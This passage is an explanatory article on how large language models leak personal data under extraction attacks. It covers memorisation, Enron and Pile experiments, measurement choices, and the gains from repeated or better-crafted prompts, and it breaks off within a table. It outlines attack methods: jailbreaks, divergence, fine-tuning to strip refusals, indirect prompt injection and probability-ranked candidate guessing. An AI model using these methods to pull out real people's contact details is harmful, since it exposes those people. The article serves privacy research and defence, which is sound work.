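# How well large language models protect personal data against extraction attacks

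## What does it mean to extract personal data from a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model learns to make these predictions from an enormous amount of existing text, some of which includes real people's addresses, contact details and medical histories. It receives more personal data once in use, because people paste letters into it and companies connect it to their files. An extraction attack is an attempt to make the model output personal data that the attacker does not already have.

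The usual term for personal data in this context is personally identifiable information (PII), which means data that identify a person or can be linked to one. *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes direct identifiers, such as an email address or a social security number, from quasi-identifiers, such as a date of birth or a zip code, which identify a person only in combination. The survey counts names as quasi-identifiers, which makes sense because many people share a name. Many experiments therefore start from a name and try to extract the person's email address or phone number.

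### From web text to assistant

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which the model processes web pages, books, code and much else, split into tokens (chunks of text often only a few characters long). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts each next token well. There is far too much data for anyone to check by hand. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens, some of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

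Companies filter personal information from their training data. OpenAI (2025) described removing duplicates and excluding websites that mainly aggregate personal data. But the summary for GPT-6 Astra describes filtering "to reduce personal information", so some may remain. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice on model training that some of the data it gathers will incidentally contain names, contact information, and work or biographical details.

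Pre-training yields a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a letter, it writes a second half. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model first trains on examples of good answers written by people. Other people then compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from their preferences to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that score highly. This further training, called "safety training" here, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. It also covers personal data. For example, Anthropic states that it trains Claude not to disclose or repeat personal data contained in its training material. The aim is to control what the model outputs, and the data may still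 be in its weights.

A company that wants a specialised model can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of the company's own text, such as past exchanges with customers.

A model can hold personal data in two places: its weights and its context. The context is everything the model reads while answering: the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents the software has retrieved, and the results of tools such as a web search. NIST traces many of these systems' security problems to the fact that data and instructions reach the model in a single stream of text, so the model can treat a sentence inside a document as an instruction.

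### One phone number in three places

Ines Kovar, an invented person, has had the same phone number for fifteen years. In 2014 her choir put it on a web page as the contact for new members. The page is gone, but a crawler had copied it, and a developer used the copy in pre-training a language model. A furniture shop fine-tuned a support chatbot on customer records that include the number. Last week a letting agent pasted her rental application into an assistant that the office shares with outside contractors.

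To extract the number that came from the choir page, an attacker has to prompt the model so that those digits are a likely continuation. The model has no entry for Ines to look up. Anthropic says that models "do not store text like a database", which is an accurate description of the mechanism. Training leaves a tendency, spread across the weights, to follow some words with others. This protects privacy less than it may seem to, because a strong enough tendency reproduces the original item exactly, which researchers call memorisation. NIST cites work in which a model, given the exact words that preceded someone's details in the training text, completed them with email addresses and phone numbers. The attacker therefore has to reconstruct enough of the text that surrounded the number, which is easier if they know the choir's name and easier still if they know the page's wording.

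To extract the shop's record, an attacker needs access to the shop's own chatbot, because the public model was not trained on it. The base developer's filters are no obstacle, since the shop supplied the text. Anyone who has received an order confirmation from the shop may also know roughly what its records look like, and can imitate the format.

Extracting the number from the rental application doesn't depend on memorisation, because the number is in the context in plain characters and the model need only copy it. The attacker needs a way to get the model to do so. A contractor with access to the shared assistant can ask about the application or request a summary of it. An outsider can try to plant instructions in another document that the assistant will read later, which is called indirect prompt injection. NIST notes that when a system retrieves a database or a PDF to give general summaries,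 a user can sometimes get the underlying rows or passages in full just by asking for them.

The three places are less separate than the example suggests. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists conversation logs among the places where sensitive information can persist even if nobody trains a model on it. OpenAI says it may use conversations in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. A number pasted into a chat could therefore, in principle, be in a model's weights a year later.

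### What the attacker has to work with

The weakest attacker can only send text and read the replies, like any chatbot user. A stronger attacker also sees token probabilities. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Some companies let programmers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, compared the main commercial interfaces and found that they gave no probabilities for GPT-5 or Claude, the top five through Microsoft's Azure service, and the top twenty for Gemini and the older GPT-4.

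Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each token helps an attacker judge its output. Suppose Ines's number has ten digits and each digit is one token. If the model had learned nothing about it, each correct digit would have a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number about one in ten billion. If training raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the whole number would have a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An attacker who sees only the text can't tell whether a ten-digit string is a confident sequence or a series of near-random picks, but the probabilities show the difference. The attacker can also generate many candidates and rank them by probability, which is the procedure that *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) assumes. A high probability is only a clue, because a model can also assign one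 to a number that belongs to nobody.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Attackers can use this to change the model, and NIST describes attacks that use it to remove refusals. Attackers are in the strongest position when they have the weights themselves, as anyone can with open models such as Llama 3 or DeepSeek-R1. They can then read every probability, retrain the model at will, and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, with no company monitoring the queries. Even so, having the weights is not the same as having the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) considers someone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and even there the goal is to find text that would train the model equally well, which need not be the original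 records.

What the attacker already knows matters as much as their access to the model. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by both. Some attackers have only the target's name. Others also know the details of a few other people in the training data and can use them as examples. The best-informed have the text that preceded the target's data in the training set. This last case is a little odd as a threat, because someone who has the original page can already read the data on it. Experiments that assume this much knowledge are better evidence of what a model has retained than of what a stranger could extract.

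Extraction attacks also differ in whose data the attacker wants. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants a particular person's data, such as Ines's number. In untargeted extraction, the attacker collects any real person's data that the model produces. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by which outputs count as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the original continuation of one particular passage, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any protected passage of a given length from the training data. Untargeted attacks are therefore easier. But a model that readily leaks data in untargeted attacks may still be of little use to somebody who wants Ines's number, and a company that tests a few hundred named people learns little about how well the model protects everyone else.

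### The main kinds of attack

Researchers have tried many techniques, most of which fall into the following groups. "Text" in the last column means that the technique only requires sending and reading text.

| Attack | How it works | Where the data are | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training text | The attacker supplies words that preceded the data in training, and the model carries on | Weights | Text, plus knowledge of the original |
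| Asking directly | The attacker names a person and requests the data, or gives the model a half-finished form to complete | Weights or context | Text |
| Jailbreak | The attacker words or constructs the request so that the trained refusal does not occur | Weights or context | Text |
| Dropping the assistant behaviour | Unusual input makes the model stop answering as an assistant and emit raw text, some of it from training | Weights | Text |
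| Fine-tuning | Further training weakens refusals or brings memorised data back to the surface | Weights | Right to fine-tune, or the weights |
| Benign-looking task | The attacker asks for a summary, a paraphrase or a redacted copy of a text that contains the data | Context | Text |

The fourth group of methods uses inputs that disrupt a model's safety training. That training is added to a base model that only continues text, so disrupting it can bring the earlier behaviour back. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, credits Nasr and colleagues with showing that this method, which they call divergence, and fine-tuning can both recover training data on a large scale through public interfaces. Divergence gives the attacker little control over the output, so it suits untargeted collection.

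The last group hardly looks like an attack, because nobody asks for anything forbidden and the same request would be ordinary office work if it came from the letting agent.

### Putting a number on resistance

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets whose data is extracted. The choice between them can change the result greatly. *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models*, a survey, reports that an early attack on GPT-2 found 78 pieces of personal data in 1,800 outputs, or about 4%. It also reports a later attack on another model with a 6.86% success rate for phone numbers, where a number counted if any of 2,308 attempts produced it. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of outputs and the second is a share of phone numbers. According to the survey, counting one success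 across many attempts inflates reported accuracy.

The safe rate is the share of extraction attempts in which the model withholds the targeted data. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measures it by placing invented personal details in legal and medical documents, giving a model the document along with a task, and checking whether the exact details appear in the answer. Exact matching takes little effort and requires no judgment, but it counts a leaked phone number as safe if the model reformats it.

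Whether a rate is safe also depends on the query budget, the number of attempts the attacker may make. If a model withholds Ines's number in 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are rarely independent (the same question often gets the same answer), but Nakka and colleagues did find that repeated and varied querying raised extraction rates up to fivefold. Liu and colleagues include the budget in their definition of protection. A model meets their standard at level *b* if an attacker who can only query the model needs an average of at least 2 to the power *b* queries to obtain any protected run of tokens of a given length. That is about a thousand queries at level 10 and a million at level 20.

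Robustness, then, is a safe rate for a stated attack, attacker and query budget. If any of these is missing, the figure is hard to interpret, and averaging over attacks can make it harder. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, had an overall safe rate of 52.5%. It leaked the data 0.0% of the time when the request was a structured database query and 93.4% of the time when the task was to paraphrase the document. A hospital choosing a model to rewrite patient letters would want the paraphrasing figure rather than the average. Even a perfect safe rate doesn't show whether the weights contain the data, because a model that never learned Ines's number and one that learned it but reliably refuses to give it out would both score 100%.

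Privacy also covers much that no extraction test measures. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five kinds of privacy incident. Two are leaks from training data and from the context. A third is the exposure of stored chats through a breach or a misleading consent screen, in which the model plays no direct part. A fourth is the use of a model with web search to gather scattered public facts about one person.

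The fifth is the guessing of traits, which people easily confuse with extraction. Suppose Ines also posts on a forum under a pseudonym and mentions a tram line, a local festival and her knees. A model might work out her city and approximate age from that. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation, where a model reproduces something specific from its training data, from inference, where it derives an attribute from the text in front of it. The harm from inference can be just as real. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* cites work in which AI agents identified pseudonymous users at scale from their writing. But deleting every record of Ines from the training data would not prevent inference, and extraction rates, even safe ones, do not measure it.

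## How much personal data do models memorise, and how is a real leak told from a guess?

Language models memorise some text because exact recall can lower their training error where general rules can't. At each point in the training text, the training software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is larger for tokens the model considered less likely, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce it. For most text, learning patterns that also apply elsewhere reduces the penalty. In an English letter, for example, "sincerely" is likely to follow "Yours". But no general rule predicts all of the phone number that Ines Kovar's choir put on its web page. The city's name may suggest the area code, but a model that has learned only rules can give each remaining digit a probability of only about one in ten. To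 reduce the penalty further, the software has to adjust the weights so that those particular digits become more likely after that particular text.

One such adjustment is small, and training on other text can undo it, but repeated copies of the page push the weights the same way each time. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of models built to study this. Its developers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in two versions. One was trained on ordinary English text, and the other on the same text with added biographies, book extracts and test questions that simulated risks to privacy and copyright. Memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so a password that occurs once is memorised more strongly in a small collection than in a large one. The developers also trained six models with the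 passages inserted at different stages, and found that a model can forget sensitive text that no longer appears in its training data.

Theoretical work suggests that some memorisation comes with accuracy and isn't just a result of careless training. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is the "long tail" of rare cases. The training data contain too few examples of these cases to reveal a pattern, so a model may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) constructs prediction problems in which every reasonably accurate model must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. These proofs concern problems chosen for the purpose and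 give no estimate of how many phone numbers a commercial model has memorised.

The 2019 paper also gives a test for memorisation. Roughly, a model has memorised an example if it gives the right answer when trained with the example and probably would not when trained without it. For Ines, the test is whether the model would have produced her number without seeing the choir's page. Nobody is going to retrain a commercial model without that page to find out, so researchers use substitutes for the test, and much of the disagreement about personal data is about how good those substitutes are.

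### Holding a text and giving it up

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) set out two widely used definitions of memorisation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. To test for discoverable memorisation, the tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, then checks whether the model, given the prefix, continues with exactly that suffix. Ines's number counts if the model completes it after reading the rest of the choir's page. A passage is extractably memorised if an attacker with no access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. By this definition, Ines's number counts only if somebody who has never seen the page can get the model to produce it.

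*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the discoverable measure as a loose upper bound on total memorisation, and the yield of actual attacks as a loose lower bound. Nasr and colleagues measured the gap for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia, collected several hundred billion tokens of output, and compared the result with an existing list of 5,010 passages that the model was known to complete when given their prefixes. This crude attack used no knowledge of the training data, but it recovered 1,799 of the passages, or about 36%. It also produced 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, so the discoverable measure is not a strict upper bound.

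Nasr and colleagues suspect that the misses come from greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model's top choice matched the training text for 36 tokens in a row. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and never returned to the original text. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

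Their definition therefore includes the number of attempts. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent attempts with the true prefix produce it at least once with probability *p* or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, this requires

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, or *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

For the passage above, with *q* = 0.162, fourteen attempts give a 90% chance of success. In a test on 10,000 emails from the training data of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while unlimited attempts could reproduce at most 9.04%. A low rate under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised little.

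Neither definition measures how much a model leaks in practice. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out that two systems that have memorised the same text can leak at very different rates, because leakage also depends on how people attack them and on what comes out by accident in ordinary use.

Nasr and colleagues counted an output as a match only if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that appeared word for word in the training data. They had checked news articles written after the training data was collected and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, so they doubled that figure to be safe. A 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But email addresses and phone numbers are far shorter, and an email address often contains its owner's name, so a lucky guess is quite possible.

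### Real addresses in the Enron emails

For short items, researchers can check each output against a list of real values from the model's training data. Makhlouf and colleagues did this with emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company. About half a million of these emails are public, and a processed copy is part of the Pile, an open collection of training text. The researchers listed every value that appeared in both the original emails and the Pile's copy, which gave them 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers.

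They tested seven models from three families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, all of which had trained on the Pile. The smallest has 70 million parameters and the largest 6 billion. The simulated attacker could only send text and read replies of up to 256 tokens, without seeing any probabilities. The prompts came in three styles, which differ in how much the attacker knows:

- a blank email header, with no name or address filled in
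- a sentence that leads up to an address or phone number, taken from a set that Zeng and colleagues had released for an earlier study
- the first twelve words of a real training email that contains a listed value.

The researchers ran each combination of model and style three times with 5,000 prompts per run, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. They searched only the text the model added and counted each distinct value once per run. The table gives the average number of real email addresses per run.

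| Model | Parameters | Blank header | Leading sentence | Real opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 172 | 27 | 163 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 |

Larger models leaked more, and leakage grew faster than size. The clearest comparison is among the Pythia models, which share their training data and design. Between the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, size increased about ninefold and the number of real addresses leaked about fortyfold. Each average is rough because it comes from only three runs (374 ± 75 for GPT-J), but the trend is much larger than this uncertainty. Model family made no consistent difference. Two small models of similar size from different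 families leaked almost the same amount, and some of the gaps between two larger ones were within run-to-run variation.

Knowing real training text barely helped the attacker find email addresses. The blank header did about as well, probably because it resembles the start of the emails the models had learned to continue. The sentences that led most directly to an address recovered the fewest real ones. These are base models, so a sentence inviting the reader to write to an address can continue with any address at all. Real text helped more with phone numbers, recovering 180 per run from GPT-J, against 76 with the blank header.

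### Fifty copies or one

Across all 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 (2.1%) of the listed email addresses and 1,091 (4.0%) of the phone numbers. These percentages are averages, and the rates differed greatly between values the models had seen rarely and those they had seen often.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Rate | Phone numbers recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
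| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% | 8 of 564 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% | 135 of 8,566 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.3% | 64 of 4,323 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% | 245 of 8,238 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% | 264 of 4,146 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% | 375 of 1,425 | 26.3% |

An address that occurred once had about a 1 in 600 chance of turning up anywhere in the 315,000 outputs, while one that occurred 50 times or more had a better than 1 in 4 chance. A fifth of the addresses occurred at least 14 times, and these made up 83% of all the addresses recovered. An address can occur 50 times without being on 50 web pages, because an email signature recurs in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one. Ines's number belongs near the top of the table if it appeared once on the choir's page, but near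 the bottom if the choir printed it at the foot of every newsletter for ten years.

These rates may not apply to current commercial models. A collection of 10 trillion tokens would be about 26 times the size of the Pile, and if the finding in *Hubble* about relative frequency holds at that scale, a model trained on it would be less likely to memorise an item that appears fifty times. But a larger collection is likely to contain more copies of the same item, and larger models memorise more. The Enron models are old and small because the method needs a public training set, which the leading companies don't provide.

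### What 1,632 email-like strings amount to

Makhlouf and colleagues also repeated part of the study by Zeng and colleagues, using the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and the leading sentences. The model wrote an average of 1,632 distinct strings per run that had the form of an email address. Only 27 of them were on the list of real Enron addresses:

27 / 1,632 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

That is about one in sixty. The share was similar for phone numbers, where 15 of 939 were real. Zeng and colleagues had reported 245 email addresses from the same model and number of prompts, without separating real ones from invented ones. If the same share of those were real, about four would have been Enron addresses, though the two studies differ in how the software picks tokens.

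Counting email-like strings exaggerates the leak, because many of the strings are invented, and it can also rank models in the wrong order. Given the blank header, the largest Pythia model wrote more such strings per run than GPT-J (6,382 against 4,963), but fewer of them were real (263 against 374). Discounting every model's count by the same percentage would not fix this, because the real share with that prompt ranged from 0.3% in the smallest model to 7.5% in GPT-J.

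The 1.7% is also a minimum, because the list covers only Enron, so a real address from another part of the Pile counts as invented. The false addresses protect real people less than their number suggests. An attacker who gets sixty addresses, one of them real, can write to all sixty. Hayes and colleagues note that outsiders can often check a phone number or a credit card number by other means.

### Personal information parroting

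Makhlouf and colleagues collected whatever personal data the models produced. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) instead used the discoverable test, which checks whether a model completes a particular item in the Pile exactly when given the text that came before it.

They first had to find personal data in the Pile, which contains 383 billion tokens. Their detectors combine regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a string's form, with further rules. For example, the rules discard a number if a word such as "ISBN" or "patent" comes just before it, and check that its area code exists. The researchers then inspected 1,750 detections by hand, some from their own detectors and some from an earlier tool. Their detectors were mostly right about email addresses, but only about 30% of their phone number detections were correct, and almost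 all of the earlier tool's were wrong. The training text itself therefore contains strings that only look like personal data. A typical one is 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which happens to begin with the area code of Dallas.

The inspection left 483 confirmed items. The researchers prompted six Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding. The table shows how often the models reproduced the whole item exactly.

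| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Across all four types, the rate rose from 2.7% in the smallest model to 13.6% in the largest. Email addresses account for much of the rise, which stops at 2.8 billion parameters. The rates for phone numbers show no clear trend, and they are based on so few items that a single number shifts them by more than a percentage point.

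Subramani and colleagues tracked memorisation through training with a similarity score that also credits partial matches. The score takes the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the true item, divides it by the item's length, and subtracts the result from 1, so an exact copy scores 1. The largest model's average score stayed level from step 70,000 to the end of training at step 143,000 (a step is one update of the weights), although the paper's abstract describes memorisation as rising with the amount of training. Shortening the text that preceded the item lowered the score, but the model still averaged 0.34 with only ten tokens of that text.

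Subramani and colleagues take this as a sign of widespread memorisation. The score alone doesn't establish that, because an output can earn partial credit for "@gmail.com" or a likely area code. The largest model got the area code right in 19.7% of cases and the complete number in 3.3%. The Pythia models also go through the Pile only about once, so halfway through training they have not yet seen many of the pages that contain the test items. If the score depended only on memorised items, it should have kept rising, but it stayed level. This may be because some items recur across the Pile, or because the model can work some out from the prompt.

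### Clues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that models infer most of the email addresses they get right. If a page mentions a person's name and employer, a model that has learned how companies form addresses can produce the right one without having stored it. They say that counting such guesses as memorisation overstates how much personal data models have stored.

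To separate the two, they measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. The cue score is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target share, divided by the length of the target, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation:

cue = longest shared run / length of target.

The overlap score ranges from 0, when the prompt and the target share nothing, to 1, when the prompt contains the entire target. For an email address, the researchers score the part before the @ and the domain separately, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits.

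Suppose Ines's email address is her full name, run together, at Gmail, and the prompt contains her name and the word "email". The prompt supplies all nine letters before the @ and four of the five letters in "gmail", since "email" contains "mail". The cue score is (9 + 4) / 14, or 0.93. Her phone number would score 0 with that prompt. But if the prompt were a web page with a ten-digit fax number that differed from her phone number only in the last digit, the phone number would score 0.9.

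Luo and colleagues applied this measure to 32 languages, using three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters whose training set is public. They gave each model the 100 tokens before a real item of personal data. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate was almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension with nearly the same digits.

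When the prompt gave a person's name, sometimes with one other detail, the largest model produced the right email address in 0.06% of attempts. Most of the correct ones were Gmail addresses formed from the name. The model got only 12 phone numbers right, all in Russian, and each time the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

Their most persuasive evidence is a control test in which the researchers gave the models the same kinds of prompt for 16,826 items that did not occur in the training data. At each level of cue, the models got these unseen items right almost as often as the ones they had trained on. If training on an address makes hardly any difference to whether a model produces it, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model memorised it. The test is close to the comparison that the 2019 definition calls for, but it compares different items under one model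 instead of the same item under two models.

The study also tested eight methods of membership inference, which try to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Nearly all the results fell between 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models may still have memorised some personal data. The detailed results for the largest model include a Belarusian email address with a cue score of 0 and an English phone number with a score of 0.20, which are hard to explain as copying from the prompt. An address can also be both easy to guess and memorised, so excluding every item with a high cue score excludes some memorised ones, and the items that remain give only a minimum for memorisation. The comparison also doesn't separate items by how often they occur in the training data. If most occurred only a few times, the Enron results would suggest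 rates near zero as well.

### A correct guess still exposes a real person

Makhlouf and colleagues count an address as leaked if it belongs to somebody in the training data, however the model arrived at it. They accept that a model may have produced some of the real Enron addresses by following the company's usual format of first name, dot, last name, but argue that "either way a real person's contact detail is exposed".

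Luo and colleagues ask whether the model has stored an item, while Makhlouf and colleagues ask whether the output contains a real person's details. The first question matters to a developer who wants to know what filtering the training text would achieve, because deleting every page about Ines would not stop a model from guessing an address that consists of her name. The second matters to the person who starts receiving the messages. But the harm also depends on what the attacker already knew. Someone who has Ines's name and her employer's address format can work out her address without a language model, so a model that does it adds very little. If the attacker started with no name, the model has supplied both the name and the address.

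The attacker's blank-header prompt contained no name or company, so GPT-J had almost nothing to copy, yet it still produced 374 real addresses per run. The objection about cues, as Luo and colleagues measure them, therefore does not apply to this result. A weaker version might apply, since the model could first write a common name and then build an address from it. But that address would be real only if someone with that name had an address in that form, and hundreds of such matches are unlikely to occur by chance alone.

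Luo and colleagues ran a similar test and found a much lower rate. They asked their models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, and only 0.29% of the largest model's email addresses were real, 140 in all. They call such leakage negligible and note that many of the outputs were generic "info@"-style addresses. The same model also produced 2,074 real phone numbers, again a tiny share of its output, though the leak still matters to the people whose numbers appeared. The gap between 0.29% and GPT-J's 7.5% is probably due to the prompts and the data. A blank header looks like the beginning of an Enron email, whereas few documents in a web crawl begin with a request for a list of addresses. The Enron emails also repeat the same addresses many times.

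The best evidence that the Enron models memorised at least part of what they produced is that their recovery rate rose with repetition in the training data. If a model were only applying a naming rule, it wouldn't matter whether an address appeared fifty times. The most frequent addresses may also have been the easiest to guess, since Enron's own staff would appear most often and share one format. But phone numbers don't follow from names, and their recovery rate climbs just as steeply. Pure chance can't explain them either, since 939 random ten-digit numbers would be expected to match one of the 27,262 real ones about 0.003 times, and GPT-Neo matched 15. Office numbers do share their opening digits, which makes a correct guess more likely and may be why phone numbers that occurred only once were recovered more often than email addresses that occurred only once.

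Hayes and colleagues tested directly for lucky guesses, though they used 50-token passages rather than single addresses. They compared Enron emails that a Pythia model had trained on with emails from a 2007 spam collection that it had not seen. For 4.4% of the Enron passages and 0.3% of the unseen ones, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the passage within 500,000 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because spam differs from office correspondence, but guesswork evidently explains little of the result for text of this length.

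A closer control may already exist for email addresses. The Pile's copy of the Enron emails lost some of the original text in processing, so the original probably contains addresses that were missing from the models' training data but have the same formats and come from the same company. Makhlouf and colleagues left these addresses off their list of real values. Counting how many of them the models still produced would give a direct estimate of how many of the 1,843 recovered addresses were guesses.

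## Which attacks obtain more than a single question does?

Many tests of memorisation give a model one prompt per person and check whether it returns the right address or phone number. An attacker who wants someone's phone number can ask a hundred times, reword the request, precede it with other people's details, or try an older version of the model. Each of these methods can recover data that a single question misses, but some recover much more than others.

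### The arithmetic of repeated tries

As before, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries, each succeeding with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has an independent 1% chance of extracting a private number, the chance of extracting it at least once is about 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. A tester who asks only once has a 99% chance of not seeing the number and marking it as safe.

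A single run understates the risk when the tester reduces its result to a yes or a no. Hayes and colleagues point out that a tester who can see the token probabilities can instead estimate *p* from that run, then use the formula to calculate the risk for any number of tries.

Often, though, the tries aren't independent. Under greedy decoding, a hundred tries with the same prompt obtain no more than one. Picking tokens at random helps, but only to a limited extent, because the software commonly discards all but the most probable tokens first. If a correct token is among those discarded, *p* is zero and more tries won't help. Liu and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and 50-token passages from web pages in the Pile. When the software chose among the 40 most probable tokens, the share of passages an attacker could extract levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000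 tries.

They propose a measure that doesn't depend on such settings. For each correct token, they look up its rank among the model's predictions. If the software chose evenly among the top *r* tokens, it would pick the one ranked *r* with probability 1/*r*, and no other setting can do better. Multiplying these fractions gives the highest possible chance of producing the whole string in one try. Suppose eight of the ten digits in Ines's number ranked first, one ranked second and one fourth. The chance would be 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so even an ideally placed attacker would need eight tries on average. A real attacker doesn't know the ranks, so the measure is an upper bound on the risk. Commercial interfaces also restrict how close an attacker can get to it. According to the study, GPT-5's interface gave users no control over how the software picks tokens, while Claude's and Gemini's gave some.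 The researchers took their measurements on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B and did not attack any commercial service.

Figures for groups of people also assume that everyone's data is equally exposed. Suppose a test of 10,000 people finds a 1% success rate. If each person's number has a 1% chance of being extracted on each try, a hundred tries will extract about 6,300 people's numbers. But if 100 people's numbers come out every time and everyone else's never do, a hundred tries will still extract only those 100.

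Real results are closer to the second case. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues gave a model only a person's name, and the best single try recovered 2.6% of the email addresses. If every address had had a 2.6% chance of being recovered on each try, 256 tries would have recovered 99.9% of them. They recovered 14.0%, so asking again helped, but not for most people in that test.

### Prompts that resemble the training text

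Much of the evidence on better prompts comes from GPT-J, released in 2021, and Pythia, released in 2023. Researchers still use these models because their training data is public, but they are small base models that were not trained to refuse requests. The rates below are therefore a poor guide to how much a current commercial model would leak, though they show which changes to an attack extract more data.

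For the email tests in *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues started with 3,333 people who appear in the Enron emails but worked elsewhere. They shared only 404 email domains, so an example shown to the model could have revealed a target's domain. The researchers kept one person per domain and dropped those with unclear names, which left 308 targets and 64 people whose details the attacker already knows. The table shows the share of targets whose email address the models produced, first for the best single try and then for all tries combined.

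| What the prompt contains | Tries per person | GPT-J, best single try | GPT-J, all tries | Pythia, best single try | Pythia, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| The name, after a learned prefix | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 7.5% | 21.8% |
| The name, after other people's names and addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| The name, after training text about someone else | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 28.5% |
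| The text that preceded the target's own address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 13.6% | 35.7% |

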